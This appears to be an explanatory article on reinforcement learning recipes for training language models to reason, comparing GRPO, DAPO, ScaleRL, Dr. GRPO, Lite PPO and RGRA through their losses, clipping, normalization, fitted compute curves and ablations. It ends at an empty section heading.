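# Complex and simple reinforcement learning recipes for language model reasoning

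## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring actions more probable. In language model reasoning, the action is a written response. The model gets a problem, usually from mathematics or programming, and writes intermediate steps and then a final answer, which a program scores by comparing it with the known answer. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses "reasoning" to mean writing intermediate steps before an answer. The model learns from the score alone, so it doesn't need to see example solutions.

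A recipe is the full set of choices behind a training run, including the starting model, the problems, the reward, the loss function and all the numerical settings. Since early 2025, published recipes have gained training stages, schedules, curricula and extra reward models, and researchers dispute how much these additions contribute. Almost all of these additions change an operation within a single training step.

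### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of problems. For each problem, the model writes several complete answers, called responses or rollouts. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities, so responses to the same problem differ. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 problems and 16 responses to each, or 8,192 responses per step. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses 256 problems and 8 responses to each.

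A program then scores each response. This score is called a verifiable reward. *DAPO* gives +1 for a right final answer and −1 for anything else, while *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 and 0. Fractions and formulas are awkward for a program to compare, so *DAPO* rewrote its 17,000 problems to have integer answers. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks for a + b + c. The score is also an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning earns full marks. For this reason, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of true-or-false problems in its training data.

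The raw score alone is not enough to determine how the model should change, because a right answer carries much more information on a problem the model usually fails than on an easy one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, therefore estimates the expected score with a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the average score of the other attempts at the same problem as the expected score. GRPO spread partly because it saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but it needs many more responses per problem.

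GRPO turns the scores r₁ to r_G of a group of G responses into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 2 of 8 responses are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped reach the answer. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

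Rarer outcomes get larger advantages in absolute value. If only 1 of the 8 responses is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If 7 are correct, each gets +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from such a zero-variance group, even though the group takes as much computation as any other.

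### Limits on each update

At the end of the step, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. Most recipes make several adjustments from one batch. He, Qu and colleagues, for example, split their 256 problems into portions of 64 and update the model four times before it writes new responses. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, and large changes based on old responses can damage it.

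PPO and GRPO limit the changes by clipping. For each token the software computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the current model and its probability under the model that wrote the response. The quantity to maximize for that token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token has a positive advantage. Once its probability has grown by 20%, the expression stops increasing, and the token gets no further push from this batch. For a token with a negative advantage the push ends after a fall of 20%. In its original form GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group.

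Because the limit is proportional to a token's old probability, it restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. *DAPO* points out that with ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The unlikely token may be the start of an approach that the model seldom tries. *DAPO* therefore uses clip-higher, which raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower one at 0.8 times, because loosening the lower limit would let updates push tokens' probabilities towards zero. After one update, the unlikely token could reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, but after ten batches that each take it to its limit, its probability would be 0.118 instead of 0.062.

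Liu and colleagues found that clipping with an upper limit of 1.2 mostly affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument. With a limit of 1.28, it shifted to common function words such as "is" and "the".

### Entropy and the KL penalty

Clip-higher is meant to keep entropy from falling. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token choices are, and for one position it is −Σ p log p over all possible tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99% to 1%. Training tends to lower entropy because it rewards what already works, and a fall close to zero early in a run is called entropy collapse. The responses to a problem then become nearly identical and tend to be all correct or all incorrect, so their advantages are zero. The model also stops finding alternatives that could have scored better.

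He, Liu and colleagues linked entropy collapse to poor results in controlled runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. With one update per batch, entropy declined slowly and test accuracy kept rising. With two or four updates, entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps, and accuracy stopped improving consistently. Adding entropy control to the four-update run, with nothing else changed, prevented collapse and raised accuracy, so low entropy was at least part of the cause and not just a symptom of training on stale responses. In another set of runs, however, fixed entropy bonuses with coefficients of 0.0005 or more eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model.

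The KL penalty is a different restraint that acts over the whole run. It adds a term to the loss that grows as the trained model's token probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy, usually the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates this divergence at each token as q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where p is the trained model's probability and q is the reference copy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the trained model has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5.

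The penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model comes from training on human preferences. The learned reward model used there is reliable only near the starting point, and a language model that strays further can exploit its errors. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out, arguing that long reasoning requires the model to move far from where it began. He, Liu and colleagues tested this in the second part of a run. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the model back towards the reference copy and accuracy barely improved, whereas accuracy rose without the penalty. Many large-scale recipes now omit it, so its absence does not show whether a recipe is simple or complex.

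### Length limits and truncated responses

Reasoning responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and generating them takes up much of the computing time. Every recipe therefore sets a length limit. *DeepSeekMath* used a limit of 1,024 tokens in 2024, while limits of 8,000 to 32,000 are common in later recipes. The software cuts off a response that reaches the limit. A response without a final answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound and nearly finished.

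When responses cut off by the length limit earn no reward, average reward equals the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. The model can therefore learn to raise its reward by writing less. He, Liu and colleagues saw this happen under a limit of 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 steps, overall training accuracy rose entirely because fewer responses were cut off, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply.

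Overlong filtering excludes truncated answers from the loss. In *DAPO*, adding it to plain GRPO raised the score on a competition test from 30% to 36%. He, Liu and colleagues tried two versions of it and found no gain once the model had 32,000 tokens to answer in. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the models differed. *DAPO* used a 32-billion-parameter model without prior training in long reasoning, while He, Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger one.

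### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most papers report pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. Since attempts vary, careful evaluations average many attempts per problem; avg@32, for example, means 32 attempts per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a problem that the model solves with probability p in each attempt.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. On a test of two problems, one model might solve each problem half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at large k is closer to a measure of how many it can solve at all.

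*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepScaleR, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, with the model it was trained from. Both were tested on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and scored by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. On the 2024 problems, training raised pass@1 by 9.0 points, pass@5 by 0.6 and pass@10 by 0.2, so it had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within ten tries. On the 2025 problems the gains were 4.4, 3.6 and 2.2 points, so some of the improvement there came from solving problems the original model had not solved in ten tries.

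### How recipes grew

The surge of reasoning recipes began in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers. Other groups struggled to reproduce its results. The *DAPO* team's first GRPO run on the model Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's own run on a model of the same family and size reached 47%. In March 2025 the team reached 50% using clip-higher, dynamic sampling, a loss averaged over tokens, and two ways of handling overlong responses.

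Researchers then tested recipes mainly on small models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. He, Qu and colleagues tabulated nine recipes for such models, published between January and October 2025, and marked which of nine techniques each one used. Eight of the recipes split training into stages. Other techniques included resetting the KL reference copy, controlling length, changing temperatures and rescuing failed responses. QuestA used two of the nine techniques and POLARIS used seven. Some groups also gave the model hints or raised the number of responses per problem to 512. *DeepSeekMath* had already used GRPO with process reward models, which score individual steps. Researchers have kept adding techniques. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) enlarges the advantages of rare correct responses to hard problems, and still uses GRPO and DAPO as baselines.

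A simple recipe, by contrast, has one stage, fixed settings and an outcome reward. The clearest example is from He, Qu and colleagues, who also omit a curriculum, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty. Their recipe still includes GRPO, a length limit and clip-higher, which they count as part of the baseline. It is therefore simple by the standards of late 2025, and comparing other recipes with it doesn't show whether clip-higher is necessary.

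### Ceiling, speed and stability

An added part can help in different ways, and a single final score does not separate them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a run by an S-shaped curve that relates the score R to the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (ceiling − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before training, and the ceiling is the score that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Together, C_mid and B determine how quickly the model approaches the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes raising the ceiling and speeding up convergence as separate aims that are often conflated.

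An example with invented numbers shows how the confusion arises. Three recipes start at 20%, B equals 1, and compute is measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

| Recipe | Ceiling | C_mid | Score at 4,000 GPU-hours | Score at 40,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 4,000 | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| Faster | 60% | 2,000 | 46.7% | 58.1% |
| Higher ceiling | 70% | 8,000 | 36.7% | 61.7% |

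If an experiment stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe would be well ahead, and researchers would reject the recipe with the highest ceiling. With ten times the compute, the recipe with the highest ceiling overtakes the faster one, whose lead over the plain recipe shrinks from 6.7 points to 1.7. A lead in a short run is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling, though saving half the compute still benefits anyone with a fixed budget.

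A ceiling is always extrapolated from a fitted curve, because nobody can observe it directly. Khatri and colleagues checked theirs by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continuing the run to 100,000, where the measured scores stayed close to the prediction. They fitted the curve to scores on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training data. Their ceiling therefore applies to one model and one dataset, and is a weaker guide to performance on other kinds of problem.

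Stability is the third benefit. A run breaks down when the reward drops, entropy collapses or explodes, or responses keep getting longer, and after that the smooth curve no longer describes it. Khatri and colleagues made their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some design choices became unstable beyond that point. A part that prevents a breakdown can look as if it raised the ceiling, since the run without it ends at a lower score. Such a part is useful only if the run would otherwise have broken down, so one that stabilizes one recipe may do nothing for another.

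### Why published models are hard to compare

Comparing the scores of published models trained with and without a technique is almost never a good way to judge it, because too much else differs between the models. The two starting models that He, Qu and colleagues used have 1.5 billion parameters each, yet before any reinforcement learning they average 37.7% and 56.7% on the same nine mathematics tests. Training compute varies as widely. The step counts and batch sizes in the same paper imply that ProRL-V2 trained on at least eight times as many responses as DeepScaleR, although both began from the same model. If ProRL-V2 scores higher, the cause could be its extra techniques or the extra training.

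Evaluation also adds noise. On a 30-problem test such as AIME, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware shifted it by up to 8. When they re-tested nine versions of one small model that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant gains across the tests. Even DeepScaleR's score on AIME 2024 varied between evaluations, from 37.0% in theirs to 40.2% in that of He, Qu and colleagues.

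An ablation avoids most of these problems by changing one part of a recipe while holding the starting model, data, compute and evaluation fixed. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that only imitates the model's own correct answers. When both used the same carefully selected problems, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher. Replacing an easy problem set with one of mixed difficulty, using GRPO both times, made a difference of 4.4 points. A comparison that changed the method and the problems together could not have separated the two effects.

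Ablations are also limited, because each result applies only to the recipe in which the technique was tested. Liu and colleagues trace much of the conflicting advice in the field to differences in data, settings and starting models. In their tests, clip-higher helped instruction-tuned models but did little for base models, or even hurt them. The order in which techniques are added matters as well. *DAPO* added its techniques cumulatively, and the last, dynamic sampling, brought the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%. That sequence doesn't show whether dynamic sampling would have added eight points to plain GRPO.

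Training results also vary from run to run. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four versions of the GRPO loss on a 1-billion-parameter model, with two training seeds each. The best and worst versions were 4.0 percentage points apart on average, and two runs of the same version differed by as much as 1.8 points. The prompt mattered far more than the loss. Training more than doubled accuracy when three worked examples preceded each problem, but hardly raised it when the prompt contained only the question.

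## Whether changes to the loss function raise the ceiling or only speed up training

Many additions to GRPO alter its loss function by changing how the software computes advantages, averages over tokens, or limits each update. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing these and other design choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and combined the best options into a recipe they call ScaleRL. Several changes appeared to raise the ceiling by a wide margin when added one at a time to a plain baseline. But removing changes one at a time from the finished recipe hardly moved the ceiling, and the runs differed mainly in speed.

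### The ScaleRL curve

The comparison uses the S-shaped curve from the previous section, where A is the ceiling and the gain over the starting score R₀ is (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Suppose a model starts at 0.20, its ceiling A is 0.60, and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 1/4. With B = 1, the denominator is 1.25 and the score is 0.20 + 0.40/1.25 = 0.52. With B = 2, the denominator is 1.0625 and the score is about 0.58. Both runs approach 0.60, but the run with the larger B gets close sooner. Reaching 95% of the total gain takes 38,000 GPU-hours with B = 1 and about 8,700 with B = 2. Before C_mid, the run with the larger B scores lower. At 1,000 GPU-hours, the score is 0.33 with B = 1 and 0.28 with B = 2.

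Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to accuracy on their held-out problems, measured every 100 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training data, because accuracy rises almost in a straight line during that period. A varied by at most 0.015 across three separate runs of ScaleRL, so the researchers treat differences in A of less than 0.02 as noise.

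### Adding one change at a time

The baseline was GRPO with clip-higher and no KL penalty. Each batch contained 16 responses to each of 48 problems, and each response could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. The model had already been trained on written examples of long reasoning.

The type of loss made a large difference. The DAPO loss clips the probability ratio ρ as GRPO does, but with clip-higher. CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, instead maximizes

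min(ρ, ε_max) · A · log π

where A is here the advantage, π is the token's current probability, and the software treats the first factor as a fixed weight. If a token's probability has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, the DAPO loss gives it no further push from that batch. CISPO with ε_max at 4 still pushes it, with a weight of 2. GSPO, a third option, computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. Both CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher fitted ceiling than the DAPO loss.

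The DAPO loss's fitted ceiling also depended on its upper clipping limit, whereas most numerical settings affect only speed. As Khatri and colleagues loosened the limit, the ceiling rose and then fell. CISPO gave about the same results with ε_max at 4, 5 or 8. GSPO was similarly insensitive to its clipping setting, but several of its runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger one.

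Numerical precision mattered just as much, although it is not part of the loss formula. The programs that generate responses and the programs that train the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the ratio ρ differs from 1 even when the model has not changed. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) in both sets of programs reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

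How advantages were normalized had little effect on performance. The researchers tried dividing them by the standard deviation of the problem's own group, as GRPO does, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and not dividing at all. They chose the batch version because it was marginally better.

The remaining choice is how to average the loss over tokens. For example, a problem might have two responses, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000.

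- A sample average, as in GRPO, gives each response half the weight, so a token in the short response counts four times as much as a token in the long one.
- A prompt average, as in the DAPO loss, gives all 5,000 tokens equal weight, so the long response has 80% of the influence. Every problem still counts equally.
- A token average pools all tokens in the batch, so problems with long responses also outweigh problems with short ones.

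Averaging the loss by prompt gave the highest fitted ceiling. Leaving zero-variance groups out of the average and dropping problems that had become easy also appeared to raise the ceiling.

These ceilings are less certain than the 0.02 margin suggests. Most of these runs stopped at about 4,000 GPU-hours, which leaves only about 17 measurements after the first 1,500 GPU-hours for fitting the curve. The margin comes from repeated runs of the finished, stable recipe. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were hitting the length limit, so some of the apparent gains in ceiling may be gains in stability.

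### Removing one change at a time

Khatri and colleagues then started from ScaleRL, returned one choice at a time to its baseline setting, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the rest. All variants reached ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, including the one without FP32 and the one that used the DAPO loss instead of CISPO.

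To compare speed, the researchers set every run's ceiling to the same average value and refitted the curves. B, the steepness of the curve, was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO loss. If both runs made half their gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, the C_mid in the paper's main fit of ScaleRL, then ScaleRL would make 95% of its gain after about 11,000 GPU-hours and the DAPO version after about 13,400, or about 22% more. This estimate is rough because the researchers could not put a reliable margin of error on B, and their main fit gave ScaleRL a B of 1.92.

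A part of a recipe can raise the ceiling when added alone but make no difference in the full recipe if another part fixes the same fault. Suppose a baseline has a ceiling of 0.52, and either of two fixes raises it to 0.61, as do both together. Removing one fix from the full recipe then changes nothing, but removing both lowers the ceiling by 0.09. FP32 and CISPO plausibly overlap in this way. FP32 makes the ratio ρ more accurate, and CISPO depends less on the exact value of ρ because a token just past a limit keeps its influence.

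Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping the parts that looked redundant. FP32 gave large gains with GRPO-style losses, and it helped again when they trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. With CISPO, users also don't have to tune the clipping limit. This is a good argument for robustness, especially for a laboratory that can't afford to repeat a long run, but it doesn't show that each part raises the ceiling of the finished recipe. The removal runs also don't show that a much simpler recipe would do as well, because they never take out several parts together. In the same study, a GRPO recipe with ordinary clipping and a sample average became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

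### Changes outside the loss that raise the ceiling

Longer responses, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling more clearly than any single change to the loss function in the finished recipe did. The values below come from Khatri and colleagues.

| Run | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 14,000-token limit, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
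| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 32,000-token limit | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Extending the length limit raised A by 0.035, more than the margin of error, but it also made C_mid more than four times as large. By these fits, after 8,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit has made about 90% of its total gain, compared with 34% for the run with the longer limit. Increasing the batch size also raised both A and C_mid. Smaller batches stalled early on outside benchmarks while still improving on held-out training problems, so a curve fitted only to the held-out problems would have missed part of the larger batch's benefit.

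The number of responses per problem mattered less. With the total batch held fixed, groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses gave ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, yet the larger batch led to much better scores on outside tests, so entropy did not explain the benefit of larger batches.

The starting model also limits what training can achieve. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The original model improved only slightly. After additional pretraining on mathematical text, it improved much more and levelled off higher, with no change to the loss.

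### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

The choice of curve can change the estimated ceiling. Researchers who study pretraining usually fit a power law, A − D/Cᴮ, where D is a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to their longest run, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, or perfect accuracy, using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

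Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-shaped curve on different models and tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming, and fitted curves to the first 200 steps. They compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one,

R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref)

in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. The researchers then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. The run on mathematics alone kept climbing and stayed closer to the log-linear curve. Predictions for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

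Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so no run can follow the log-linear curve forever. But if two curves fit the data equally well and only one has a ceiling, the data can't determine where the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues also derived both curves from a simplified model of training and showed that each is a good approximation over a limited range of compute. The long ScaleRL runs bend towards a plateau, so their ceilings are much better supported than those from the first round of short comparisons.

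### How much of DAPO's gain comes from the loss

*DAPO* describes a complete training system with released code and data. Its ablation table lists AIME 2024 scores, averaged over 32 attempts, after each part is added to the recipe.

| Recipe | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38% | 2 |
| + graded penalty for overlong responses | 41% | 3 |
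| + token-level loss | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

Only clip-higher and the token-level loss change the formula for clipping or averaging, and they account for 3 of the 20 points when the changes are added in this order. The other 17 came from the treatment of overlong responses and the choice of problems in each batch. Gains of one or two points on 30 problems are small, and repeated attempts at the problems don't remove the variation between training runs.

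The table's final scores don't measure speed or stability, and *DAPO* describes stability as the main benefit of the token-level loss. With GRPO's sample average, entropy and response length grew in an unhealthy way because each token in long stretches of repetition and gibberish carried little weight. The complete system also overtook DeepSeek's run in half as many training steps, which is evidence that it trains faster.

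### Dr. GRPO and the two divisions

GRPO divides by the length of a response when averaging its tokens and by the group's standard deviation when computing advantages. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that both divisions bias training, and their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes them.

Dividing by length gives every token in a short response more weight. This favours short responses when the answer is correct and long ones when it is wrong, because a longer wrong response receives a smaller penalty per token. This bias could cause some of the growth in response length that is often read as a sign that a model is learning to reason more deeply. The researchers found the same division in five widely used software packages for PPO, although PPO's original formula does not include it.

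GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives more weight to problems that the model rarely or almost always solves. If 4 of 8 responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages of correct and wrong responses are 1/0.5 = 2 apart. If only 1 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the advantages are about 3 apart. Without the division, they would be 1 apart in both cases. GRPO therefore gives the rarely solved problem 1.5 times as much weight as the half-solved one, or about 2.1 times as much if 1 of 16 responses is correct. The extra weight is the same if only 1 response is wrong.

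Whether dividing by the standard deviation is a flaw depends on what training should maximize. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with large groups, the division amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the chance of solving a problem. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 50% to 54%. Anyone who wants the highest average accuracy therefore has reason to remove the division, but those who mainly want progress on problems the model rarely solves may prefer to keep it.

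Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and found Dr. GRPO more efficient. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, though the length division is the more obvious cause of a change in length. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight processors. This shows that a recipe can work well with little compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

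*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports the opposite trend in length. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With a weak KL penalty, GRPO's responses became shorter, and some gave an answer with no reasoning. Both results are compatible with the length division, which favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. Which effect is stronger may depend on how often the model succeeds. Lian also found that the token-level loss produced longer responses that were not necessarily more accurate.

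*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compares four modified versions of the loss, including Dr. GRPO, with standard GRPO. The other three divide by a constant instead of the response length, divide by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation, or reinforce only above-average responses. Only Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO with both seeds, by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points. The larger lead is no bigger than the difference between seeds, and all versions were still changing when training ended after 80 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about their ceilings.

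### *Tricks or Traps?* and Lite PPO

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues asked whether the right loss depends on the model and the data. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version already trained to follow instructions. They made three training sets of 5,000 problems, labelled easy, medium and hard. Training lasted 500 steps, each using 8 responses to each of 128 problems, with responses usually limited to about 8,000 tokens. They tested the models on six collections of mathematics problems.

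Removing the division by the standard deviation of the scores made training more stable on easy problems. As the model learned to answer nearly all of them correctly, the standard deviation shrank, and dividing by it produced very large updates. On hard problems, where scores stayed mixed, the division made little difference.

The best overall choice was to subtract the mean of the problem's own group and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage to smaller updates. Updates are indeed smaller when the batch has a fairly even mix of successes and failures. At 50% accuracy, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a group with 7 of 8 correct. But at 95% accuracy, the batch's standard deviation falls to 0.22, and dividing by it makes updates larger than GRPO's. Smaller updates therefore can't be the whole explanation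 on easy data.

The best averaging method depended on the type of model. A token-level loss helped base models learn faster and reach a higher peak, while GRPO's sample average was better for aligned models on most datasets. Clip-higher helped aligned models more than base models. Its best upper limit was 1.32 times the old probability, the highest value tested, for the aligned 4-billion-parameter model and 1.28 times for the 8-billion-parameter one. Overlong filtering helped when responses were limited to 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000, where many of the responses it removed were endless repetitions. This agrees with what He, Liu and colleagues found at 32,000 tokens.

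For base models, Liu and colleagues then combined only two changes, the mixed normalization and the token-level loss, with ordinary PPO clipping and no value model. This recipe, Lite PPO, outperformed both GRPO and the full set of DAPO techniques. Its advantage on the 4-billion-parameter base model was stability, since it kept improving while the other two methods peaked and then collapsed.

Lite PPO shows that adding techniques can make a recipe worse, but its comparison doesn't establish that DAPO is worse in general. It used only base models, which don't benefit from clip-higher, one of DAPO's techniques. The published settings list a single random seed, and the results are learning curves without a table of scores. For aligned models, training added only about 2 points of accuracy in total, which leaves little room for one loss to beat another.

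### Where the two studies disagree

On normalization, Liu and colleagues found a clear advantage for dividing by the batch's standard deviation, while Khatri and colleagues found all three options nearly equal. Problem difficulty probably explains part of the difference. Accuracy in the main ScaleRL runs levelled off near 0.6, so scores in a batch stayed mixed. *Tricks or Traps?* also found that dividing by the standard deviation mattered little when scores were mixed. ScaleRL's optimizer, AdamW, also rescales updates by their recent size, so dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number has little effect as long as that number changes slowly. Group size may matter too, since a standard deviation computed from 8 responses is noisier than one computed from 16.

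The "prompt average" in the ScaleRL study and the "token-level" loss in *Tricks or Traps?* are the same formula, so the different names hide part of the studies' disagreement about averaging. *Tricks or Traps?* would predict that GRPO's sample average suits the ScaleRL model best, because that model had already learned from reasoning examples and is therefore more like an aligned model than a base one. Khatri and colleagues instead found the highest fitted ceiling with the prompt average. Their model's responses could be nearly twice as long as those in *Tricks or Traps?*, which leaves more room for differences in length to matter, and their training runs were much longer. However, switching the finished recipe back to the sample average left the ceiling within the margin of error. The two studies may therefore disagree more about how quickly training approaches its ceiling than about how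 high that ceiling is. No experiment has yet varied the starting model, length limit and averaging method together.

### Removing clipping altogether

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) simplified GRPO into a method called RGRA, which keeps the group-based advantages and the KL penalty but drops clipping and the ratio ρ. They also tested GRPO without negative advantages, and REINFORCE, an older method that here multiplies each update by the raw reward. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems, with responses of at most 512 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five English mathematics tests.

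| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| RGRA | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| REINFORCE with raw rewards | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

RGRA did at least as well as GRPO on all three models, though its lead never exceeded one point. But on two Chinese mathematics tests, it led by 3.7 and 3.6 points with the Qwen models and trailed by 3.5 with Llama. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that removing clipping improves results, but the results show that small models can learn without it. Comparing each response with its group mattered more, since without that comparison the larger Qwen model ended below its starting score. Learning only from above-average responses was especially harmful for the smallest model,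 which also ended below its starting score.

The result is narrow because clipping matters only when the model has changed since it wrote the responses. If training makes one update from each fresh batch, ρ equals 1 apart from numerical error, clipping never acts, and GRPO and RGRA make the same update. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, and ScaleRL lets training run up to 8 updates ahead of the model that writes the responses. In those recipes ρ can move well away from 1, and the choice between clipping and CISPO's capped weights affects training.

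## Training in stages of growing response length

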